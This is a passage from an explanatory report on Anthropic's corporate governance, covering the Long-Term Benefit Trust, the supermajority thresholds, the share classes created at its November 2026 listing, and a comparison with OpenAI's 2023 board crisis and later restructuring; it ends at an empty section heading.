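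A sceptic in the same debate doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions of dollars if the Trust could force a long pause in Anthropic's work. Someone replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything when the likely gains are large. Amazon and Google may also have thought a pause was unlikely.

Anthropic's general counsel soon responded, telling TIME that the two companies' Anthropic stock carried no votes and so would not count towards any supermajority needed to rewrite the Trust's rules. The Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed, also carried no votes.

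### The percentages in the certificate

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and quoted the key passage in full in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The passage defines a "Transfer Approval Threshold", the level of stockholder support needed to change the part of the certificate that gives the Trust its powers.

Stockholders could reach the threshold through a group vote or a pooled vote. In a group vote, the co-founders, the Series A investors and the other investors with voting preferred stock each had to agree separately. A pooled vote counted all the voting shares together, except the Trust's. The required proportions rose in November 2025, a year after the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

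| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group vote: co-founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Group vote: Series A stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Group vote: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Pooled vote: all voting shares except the Trust's | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Anthropic had publicly described "sufficiently large supermajorities", but until November 2025 the group vote required only a bare majority of each group. Stein-Perlman called the description odd and misleading if it referred to these terms, but acknowledged that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead.

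The certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve such an amendment. On a five-member board, that means four directors, so once the trustees had chosen three, at least two of those three would have had to approve the amendment. On the seven-member board that Narasimhan joined, it means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees could also remove a director who seemed likely to approve it, if they found out in time.

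Stein-Perlman thought the board vote would protect the Trust well against changes to the certificate. But the vote might not help if stockholders could get the same result by changing the Trust Agreement, which was still secret.

Even so, the percentages weakened the argument from Anthropic's silence, because the thresholds it had kept quiet about turned out to be fairly hard to meet, at least from November 2025. After trying to work out how the shares were divided, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable".

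### Who would have had to agree?

Stockholders would probably have found it very hard to reach 85% of the votes without the co-founders, although the exact split of votes is uncertain. Stein-Perlman found that some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, but could not tell from public information which investors held which.

| Holder | Had votes? | Role in the group vote | Role in the pooled vote |
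|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | Yes | 75% of their stock must agree | Counted |
| Series A investors | Yes | Half of their stock must agree | Counted |
| Series B investors | No | None | None |
| Later investors | Some | 75% of their voting stock must agree | Voting stock counted |
| Employees | Unclear | None | Any voting stock counted |
| Amazon and Google | No, as of 2024 | None | None |
| The Trust | Only to elect its own directors | None | Excluded |

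Amazon and Google were large owners. According to TIME, each held less than 15% of the company in 2024. Among the contracts Anthropic filed in October 2026, Rijo found one that capped Amazon's stake at 12%. There is no sign that either company later gained votes. Anthropic wrote on the cover page of its prospectus that its non-voting stock is held mainly by "strategic business partners", but it did not name them there.

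Excluding their shares makes everyone else's votes count for more. If a quarter of Anthropic's stock carried no vote, 85% of the votes would represent about 64% of all the stock, and opponents could block a change with a little over 11% of all the stock.

The co-founders may have held about that much. Weinberg and Pau reported that the co-founders had no extra votes per share before the listing. Their stakes were also small by the standards of technology founders. If the seven together owned 12% of the company in this example, they would have had 16% of the votes and could have blocked a pooled vote alone. At 10%, they would have had about 13% of the votes and needed allies with roughly another 2%.

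Those allies would not have been hard to find. The certificate measured the 85% against all outstanding voting shares, not just those voted, so an employee who ignored the ballot or an investment fund that abstained counted as a no. By Rijo's account, Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote shares belonging to two charities, which would have helped if they were already in force.

New stock could slowly erode this protection, because each funding round that created voting shares reduced the co-founders' percentage of the total. The certificate required Anthropic to give the trustees five days' notice before it sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes, but several smaller sales could shift the balance of votes without requiring notice. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold but admitted not knowing how much trouble that would cause the company.

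The group vote counted the co-founders' stock separately, so new investors could not dilute their votes. If the seven held equal amounts, four of them could have given the group's consent before November 2025. After that, six had to agree, because five would have held only 71% of the group's stock, which was below the new threshold. Two objecting co-founders could then have blocked a group vote, though not necessarily a pooled one.

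The Series A investors also had to consent in the group vote. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. A profit-minded buyer might have had trouble persuading them to dismantle a body set up to guard against those dangers. Employees had no say in a group vote, however much stock they owned.

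This makes the failsafe look quite different from the one Stein-Perlman feared in 2024. Outside investors probably could not have used it against the co-founders, but the co-founders and most of the investors could have used it together. With their combined support, the group vote was much easier to win than the pooled one. A serious dispute between the trustees and Dario Amodei over a risky model might well put the co-founders and the investors on the same side. The co-founders designed the Trust and had shown no wish to end it, but the Trust was meant to provide a check that did not depend on their judgment.

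### An override missing from the certificate

In October 2026, loops read the certificate that Anthropic had amended the month before and found nothing that allowed other stockholders to override the Trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock, which would end the trustees' right to elect directors, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the Trust must lie in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

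This seems to contradict the 85% vote that press coverage has presented as necessary to overrule the trustees. One explanation is that the September amendment removed an override from the certificate, but loops compared the new text with older versions on other points and mentioned no such change.

85% was probably never enough by itself under the certificate. In a footnote to the 2024 post, Stein-Perlman noted that the Class T stock seemed to last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers before then. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside, but loops's reading of the conversion clause suggests it was right. Delaware law also supports it, since holders of a class of stock get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that class's rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so its trustees could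 vote such an amendment down.

The failsafe could still work through the Trust Agreement. If a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite that contract, they could replace the trustees or require them to consent to the conversion of the Class T stock. The Trust would then give the consent the certificate requires and lose its board seats without any amendment to the certificate. The stockholders might not need the support of 75% of the board either.

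The percentages in the Trust Agreement were probably the same, because Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the other key agreements all used a single set of amendment processes. If that was still true in 2026, 85% is a fair figure for the pooled vote, although it leaves out the group vote. But the figure comes from a 2024 copy of the certificate, and outsiders had never seen the Trust Agreement, which mattered most.

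A second contract, the Voting Agreement, was also unpublished. A reader of Stein-Perlman's 2024 post wondered whether it might let someone else direct how the trustees vote their Class T stock. If it did, stockholders could have controlled the Trust without abolishing it. There is no evidence that the agreement contained such a term. The agreement also defined who counted as a founder, so nobody could be sure whose stock the group vote included without seeing it.

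### Enforcing the Trust is not the same as ending it

Stein-Perlman had at first also suspected that Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders could easily subvert the Trust by using their right to "enforce" it. Someone independent of the company then told Stein-Perlman that the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but had not verified it.

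That explanation fits a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries and needs someone to act in their place. The terms require the trustees to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive when appointing a new trustee. If the trustees didn't, the company could ask a judge to make them follow the procedure. It could not use the lawsuit to take away the trustees' right to elect directors, because the terms give them that right.

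Under the failsafe, stockholders with enough votes could change the Trust's terms themselves. They did not have to go to a judge or show that the trustees had done anything wrong.

Stockholders could still put some pressure on the trustees by suing to enforce the Trust's terms. The Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, and one reader of the 2024 post asked whether trustees were therefore obliged to ensure that Anthropic made a profit. If they were, an investor could sue them for electing directors who kept delaying products. The requirement to have held stock for some time would at least stop an activist from buying shares and suing immediately.

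### Was the failsafe a weakness?

In a paper on AI companies' governance, Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, emphasised that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They thought this failsafe made Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported Fried's view that this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who want to keep their positions will push the company in their preferred direction but back off if investors really object.

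Stein-Perlman had predicted the same behaviour two years earlier and considered it a danger, arguing that the trustees exist to resist stockholders with a lot of money at stake, so a Trust that gives way to them under pressure adds little. Fried, by contrast, argues that people whom nobody can remove may do great damage to a company without helping their cause.

How far the trustees would have had to give way depends on who could take away the Trust's power. If investors needed most of the co-founders to join them, as the certificate suggests, trustees who had the co-founders' support had little to fear from investors. The trustees would have had much more reason to back down in a dispute with the co-founders. Fried acknowledged that nobody had tested the arrangement under pressure.

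### The last months before the listing

In September 2026, as Anthropic planned to go public, it asked its stockholders to approve a new structure that would give the seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who disliked the Trust could have demanded its end in return for their votes.

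If anyone tried to take the Trust's power away, they failed, since the certificate that Anthropic amended that month left the trustees with four of the seven seats. loops regarded the amendment as a stopgap and expected a more interesting one just before the listing, when the co-founders would receive their special voting rights.

The Trust's survival is some evidence, though not strong, that no group of stockholders large enough to abolish it wanted to. An investor with doubts about the trustees might reasonably have avoided a dispute weeks before a listing that was expected to bring enormous profits.

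Outsiders could not be sure that stockholders had left the Trust's own terms unchanged, because the Trust Agreement was not available to them. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had asked Anthropic to promise to announce any major change to the Trust promptly. Anyone could request the certificate from the state of Delaware. Willison (2026) found Stein-Perlman's copies of it in a public online folder that February, but the most recent dated from 2024.

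Anthropic kept the trust and founder agreements secret until 26 October, when, according to Rijo's list, it included them among the exhibits to its registration statement. More than three years earlier, the company had first told the public that stockholders could overrule the trustees.

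## What did the November 2026 stock market listing change?

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The public offering came to $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

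The Trust kept its right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide, and outside investors lost the one board seat they had been able to fill.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, such as mergers, stockholder proposals and the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

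| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees, but not the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
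| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The public can buy only Class A shares. The largest outside owners hold Class N, which has no vote. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. Amazon's stake is above the 12% cap that Rijo found in one of its contracts, so the cap presumably does not cover the whole stake. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. About a third of all Anthropic stock has no vote. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

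The seven companies in the private sale (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC) also received Class N. Five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers' contracts set terms such as when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, so a supplier can have some influence over the company without a vote. Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

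Class E is the most unusual of the five. It pays employees nothing, so they vote with it as employees rather than investors, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described the matters they vote on as "specified protections", one of which may concern the Trust.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

The co-founders needed a special share to control the general vote because they own so little of the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Dario Amodei had about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. When Anthropic filed the S-1, each of the seven co-founders had about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at $83 a share. Together they owned about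 a tenth of the company.

Their percentage is likely to shrink, because Anthropic may sell more stock to help pay for roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many shares Anthropic sells.

The co-founders can also vote their Class A shares. These make up perhaps a seventh of the class and would add about seven percentage points, giving the co-founders around 57% of the general vote when all seven agree.

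The S-1 calls the company that holds the Class F share the "Founder LLC". Its first members were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the founders who are still members decides how to vote the share, so four are enough while all seven remain.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a stockholder proposal that Class A holders support by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40% in favour, and the proposal passes.

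Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. That founder would still hold about $400 million in stock at the offer price. Giving away most of a fortune makes it easier to accept a costly delay for the sake of safety. It also means that a founder with little left to lose financially could help decide the outcome for stockholders with a great deal to lose.

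The Class F share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. That could take decades. If only three remain, two of them form a majority and could control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

After the share lapses, Class A holders will decide the general vote, but they will not be able to replace the board quickly. According to the Reuters article carried by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term that ends in a different year. This arrangement, called a "staggered board", was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have dropped it this century and now elect every director each year.

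### Who fills the seven seats

| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | The Trust, with extra approval needed for one |
| Two | Common stockholders | The general vote, which the co-founders control |
| One | Preferred stockholders | The general vote, which the co-founders control |

The last row shows the largest change to the board. Investors in preferred stock used to elect their own director, Yasmin Razavi, but whoever holds that seat now needs the co-founders' votes to keep it.

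Zinner found that the Trust had held its right to four seats since February 2026, under the certificate of incorporation then in force, so the right did not come from the November listing. Chris Liddell joined the board in February and Narasimhan in April.

How much the extra approval weakens the Trust depends on who must give it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, mentioned the approval when describing the proposed certificate, as did Zinner after the listing, but neither said who must give it or which seat it covers. It hardly weakens the Trust if it belongs to the trustees' own appointees, but if it belongs to the co-founders, the Trust can fill only three of seven seats alone, and its majority depends on a director whom the founders also accept.

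The trustees still choose their own successors by majority vote and can serve any number of terms. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of an appointment. Anthropic also stated in the S-1 that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI noted.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Anthropic published the Trust Agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to the S-1. This disclosed how much stock an investor needs to enforce the agreement, a question the company's lawyers had left open in 2023.

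To sue, an outside investor, or a group acting together, must have held at least 10% of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares", as defined in the agreement, continuously for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that belong to the trustees, so the threshold is in practice about 10% of the Class A stock, which would cost roughly $90 billion at the offer price. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests.

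Nobody who first bought stock in the listing can meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. Amazon's and Google's Class N stock does not count toward the 10% requirement because it has no general voting rights.

Anthropic, the trustees and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% test. An ordinary stockholder who thinks the trustees are breaking their own rules must therefore persuade one of these parties to act. Sharma pointed out that stockholders have other legal remedies, since the 10% rule applies only to enforcing the Trust. Still, the parties best placed to sue the trustees are the other trustees, the company they oversee and its founders.

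### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Changing the Trust's terms is a greater power than enforcing them. Before the listing, changes depended partly on separate votes by groups such as the Series A investors. Such groups usually cease to exist when a company goes public and its preferred stock becomes common stock, so Anthropic needed a new way to count votes on changes.

In his reading of the S-1, Mowshowitz wrote that the co-founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. His comments were part of a list of ten takeaways, which did not give the percentages or procedure this would require.

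The existence of Class E stock supports his reading. Anthropic created a class that earns its holders nothing, lets them vote on only a few matters and excludes the co-founders. That makes sense if employees are supposed to approve or reject certain changes that the founders want. If the co-founders held Class E stock, they would vote twice on their own proposal.

The founders almost certainly cannot override the trustees with the general vote alone. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could still reject any amendment to the certificate that took away its four seats. Overriding the trustees would probably still require going through the Trust Agreement.

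The 10% test for lawsuits excludes the Class F share, which complicates Mowshowitz's reading. If votes to amend the Trust Agreement also exclude it, the founders would have only their Class A shares, about a seventh of the total, and would need the support of many other stockholders as well as the employees. Alternatively, the agreement could require the Class F holder's separate consent, just as it gives that holder a separate right to sue. The founders could then block a change but might still need several other groups to make one.

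Stokel-Walker wrote that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, though he did not list them. This suggests that changing it is harder than "founders plus employees" implies.

"Overrule" could also mean several things. Reversing one choice of director would be a far greater intrusion than correcting a defect in how the Trust works, and ending the Trust would be greater still. Large majorities might be able to do some of these but not others.

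The reading is plausible but not established. The evidence shows that the founders cannot vote the Trust away with their 50.1% alone, and that employees have a say in some protections. It does not show that the founders and employees together are enough.

If Mowshowitz is right, the employees are an important check. Some joined Anthropic because of its mission and might defend the Trust against the founders. But they also work under two of the founders, and those who own Class A stock would lose money if a cautious board held back a valuable model. Much would depend on how large a majority had to agree and whether they could vote in secret.

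Jesse Fried had argued that the trustees would behave moderately because investors could end the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trustees would instead need to avoid antagonising the founders and the staff at the same time, and investors who were not also employees would matter much less.

Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Trust's share. It wrote in the S-1 that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters reported that if someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow provisions about Anthropic's public benefit purpose. That would limit the damage, but the new holder could elect directors who interpreted the purpose loosely.

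### What stockholders lose at a "controlled company"

Nasdaq does not require a "controlled company" to have a majority of independent directors. It also exempts the company from the rule that independent directors must decide or recommend executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates.

The reason for the exemption is that a majority owner can protect itself. If a family owns 60% of a company and thinks the chief executive's pay is excessive, it can elect directors who will cut that pay. Smaller stockholders benefit too, because the family loses money on the same terms as they do.

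Anthropic doesn't fit this idea well. According to Reuters, Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over its board, and the Trust has no claim on its profits. If the directors overpaid the executives, the trustees would lose nothing. They might still object, since an overpaid executive has more reason to protect the share price, but they have no financial motive to object on stockholders' behalf.

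Anthropic is already using the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Ordinary Nasdaq rules would not allow an executive on that committee except in unusual circumstances. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board. Anthropic's also receives advance notice from the trustees when they plan to appoint a new trustee, and Amodei is one of the managers the Trust is meant to check.

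### The complaint from outside investors

On the day of the filing, Wise (2026) made the basic criticism in *Anthropic IPO Live*: the public could buy stock with one vote per share but could never outvote the seven co-founders. Anthropic itself warned, in a passage that Lichtenberg quoted, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders decide.

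Ordinary stockholders can still sell their shares, sue in some circumstances and vote if the founders deadlock, but they cannot use an election to replace a director who has performed badly.

Large investors have long objected to unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many American pension funds, wants companies to end them within seven years of listing. Anthropic instead tied the end of Class F to the number of founders who remain, so stockholders cannot know when they will gain control of the general vote.

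Yet the practice is spreading. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Ritter also found that technology companies with two or more classes of stock outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand special votes, because investors want the stock anyway.

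Investors evidently wanted Anthropic's shares, which closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, about 7% above the offer price. Buyers accepted the terms at that price, but an investor might dislike having no real vote and still buy because of the company's growth.

### Anthropic's case for insulation

Anthropic argued in the S-1 that its co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Before the listing, people familiar with the plan told Weinberg and Pau that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure from outside stockholders.

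Suppose the board delays a model for three months and the stock falls by a quarter. At most listed companies, an activist fund could buy a stake, nominate its own directors and ask other angry stockholders to elect them. At Anthropic, the founders could defeat all of those candidates. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. The voting structure protects the founders' jobs, but it also addresses Anthropic's long-standing worry about AI falling into the hands of authoritarian or malicious people.

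The Trust already provided some of this protection, because no activist or bidder could fill its four board seats. Class F mainly adds control of the other three seats and of mergers, on which the Trust has no general vote.

Financial commitments can also put pressure on a company, as votes can. Sharma urged investors to ask whether a company could afford to pause, and suggested that boards have their finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If the payments are spread evenly, more than $17 billion would fall due during a 90-day delay, while the company waited for the new model's revenue. The listing raised about $117 billion after fees, so Anthropic can better afford to wait than it could a few weeks earlier.

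The weakness in the argument is that Class F would protect the founders whatever they decide, whether stockholders want a faster release or think a release is reckless. The founders also have a financial interest. Even after giving away 80% of their stock, each would have about $4 billion of it left at the offer price.

### Do the founders or the trustees have the last word?

The two groups have different kinds of power, and adding their powers together as shares of a single vote is misleading, as Popular AI observed. The table assumes that all seven directors are in office.

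| Decision | The Trust | The co-founders | Other Class A holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Trust's four directors | Decides, subject to approval for one seat | No general vote | No vote |
| Choosing the other three directors | No vote | Decide | Cannot win against the founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Its four directors can do it | Can resist only through directors they elect | No vote |
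| Merging the company with another | Its four directors can block it | Can block it | Cannot force or block it |
| Running the company from day to day | Advises | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei lead it | No role |

The Trust's directors can block a merger in a board vote and the founders can block it in the stockholder vote, so neither group can sell Anthropic without the other's agreement.

Mowshowitz thinks the founders hold the deciding power. Apart from any right to overrule the Trust, the strongest evidence for this is that they can do a lot without having to win a dispute. They lead the company, propose its plans and know more about its models than part-time directors can. The trustees and the directors they appoint have to notice a problem first, and then they can lose the vote through a single defection or empty seat.

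Zinner, by contrast, emphasised that the founders' majority of the general vote does not let them elect the whole board. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. Dario Amodei cannot replace the directors appointed by the Trust, even with the support of the other six founders, unless the founders have some way to change the Trust.

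The founders therefore have more influence over Anthropic's routine decisions, while the Trust can remove the person in charge. Whether the Trust could keep that power in a serious dispute depends on the amendment rules and on who must approve the fourth seat. The balance will shift again if the Class F share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, since no other holder would then have a guaranteed hold on the board.

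### What this means for Narasimhan's seat

The co-founders cannot use the Class F share to vote Narasimhan off the board, because the share has no vote in elections for the Trust's directors. Public stockholders cannot vote him off either, and Dario Amodei, whom Narasimhan helps oversee, cannot dismiss him.

The trustees can remove Narasimhan from the board. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors. Four of the five trustees were in office at the time of the listing. If they decide on directors by majority vote, as they do on new trustees, three would have to agree to remove him.

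Delaware law may allow one exception. When a single class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Cause means something like serious misconduct, and disagreeing with the founders about a model would not qualify. If there is cause, all stockholders vote on the removal unless the company has arranged otherwise, so the founders' 50.1% might count in that vote.

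Narasimhan needs the trustees' continued support to keep his seat. He may also need someone else's approval if he holds the seat with the extra requirement. The founders could threaten his position indirectly if they and the employees were able to change the Trust, since new trustees could replace him. To win a vote on a full board, he needs the support of at least three of the other six directors, and the founders control the elections of three of those six.

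Narasimhan would be harder to remove if he were still on the board after the founders left. He would then serve three-year terms on a staggered board, whose directors stockholders can remove only for cause under Delaware's default rule. Anthropic can opt out of that rule in its certificate of incorporation. If it has not, the trustees would lose much of their control over the directors they appointed just as those directors became the most powerful people in the company.

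## What has happened at other companies whose boards were meant to protect a mission?

With a majority, the directors elected by the Trust could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but they are not known to have tried. In November 2023, directors with a similar mission at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tried to dismiss their chief executive. They backed down within days, although they had more legal power than the Trust's directors have.

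### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors could buy a share of the subsidiary's profits, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. The board did not answer to shareholders, and even Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars, could not tell it what to do (Fortune, 2023).

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year and nobody replaced them, which left six members and made four votes a majority. On Friday 17 November, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

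Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board hired an interim chief executive instead, and Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

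### Why legal power was not enough

The directors reversed the decision themselves, without a court order or stockholder vote, because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

Employees could make that threat because California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. They also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' holdings that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many also trusted Altman more than they trusted directors they barely knew.

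Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had rights to use the technology, so it could offer the staff much the same work. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, commented that hiring Altman and his team would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to Matteo Gatti in the online law journal Jotwell.

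The directors made their position worse by saying so little. Employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without being able to examine the accusation against him. Toner gave examples the following May, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Those examples might have won over some employees in November, but by May it was too late to change the outcome.

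Accounts differ on how much the crisis was about safety. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but hastily, without warning important parties or giving Altman a chance to respond. The episode is therefore better evidence of what can happen when directors dismiss a popular chief executive than of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model.

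### Would it go the same way at Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave people without a financial stake the power to choose directors. OpenAI's outside directors held no equity and helped choose their own successors, and Anthropic's trustees hold no stock.

Anthropic's employees are just as free to leave as OpenAI's were. Amazon and Google each own a large part of the company, supply it with computing and develop their own models, so either could make an offer like Microsoft's. Anthropic's co-founders have also left an employer together before, when they quit OpenAI to start the company. But moving Anthropic's thousands of employees would be harder than moving OpenAI's 770, and some would presumably side with directors who had a good reason for acting.

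The listing changes the financial pressure without removing it. Unlike many at OpenAI, employees with publicly traded stock do not depend on a single private sale, but they would see the price fall within minutes of an announcement that the board had dismissed Dario Amodei.

If the dispute concerned a particular model, Anthropic's directors could explain themselves more easily because they could cite a Risk Report and outside reviewers' comments, neither of which OpenAI's board had. If the dispute were about honesty, as OpenAI's was, Anthropic's directors would still have to decide how much of their evidence to publish.

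Separating the trustees from the directors could help too. The directors who dismissed Altman also had to withstand the pressure to bring him back, and nobody above them could insist that they keep to their decision. If Anthropic's directors gave in to similar pressure, the trustees could replace them. That would take courage, and if most of the staff were threatening to resign, the trustees might well agree with the directors that giving in was the lesser harm.

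Anthropic's directors would be weaker than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI's board removed Altman as a director when it dismissed him as chief executive, but if Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei, he would keep his seat because the founders' vote decides who holds it.

### Who can remove OpenAI's directors now?

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which, as OpenAI put it, "controls the for-profit business". The Foundation appoints every director of the company. It also owns about 26% of the stock but does not need that stake to keep control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explained that a special Class N share would let the Foundation control the board even if it sold the whole stake. (Anthropic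 uses the name "Class N" for the opposite, stock without a vote.)

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says the Foundation has the sole right to hire directors but a "non-exclusive right to fire" them, so other stockholders can presumably also remove a director under some conditions.

The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors choose and remove one another. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take a charity's directors to court, and they reviewed the reorganisation for a year before letting it proceed.

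Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it oversees, so they oversee themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, puts the number at nine of 11. California's agreement with OpenAI required the Foundation to add a director who was not on the company's board. The Foundation met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. It linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general.

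| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors? | The existing directors | The Foundation | The Trust for four seats, the general vote for three |
| Do those who choose also sit on the board? | Yes | Nine of 11 do | The trustees do not |
| Who can remove directors? | The other directors | The Foundation, and probably other stockholders | The trustees, for the Trust's four |
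| Does the mission body own a stake in the profits? | It controlled the subsidiary and had a claim on later profits | About 26% of the stock | No |
| Must directors weigh investors' returns in a safety decision? | No | No | Yes, among other interests |

OpenAI's rules on safety are stricter on paper than Anthropic's. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's directors must ignore investors on safety and security matters, and a Foundation committee can block the company's actions in those areas. Not For Private Gain reads the committee's authority as including the power to halt the release of a model. Anthropic's directors have to weigh stockholders' returns even when a model may be dangerous.

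Anthropic better separates the people who oversee the company from the board that runs it. If OpenAI's company board approved a risky release, nine of the 11 people who could object through the Foundation would already have taken part in the decision. Anthropic's trustees would not have taken part in a similar decision by its board, though they would be less well informed about it.

OpenAI may soon have public stockholders as well. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted draft papers for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

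### When guardians do too much

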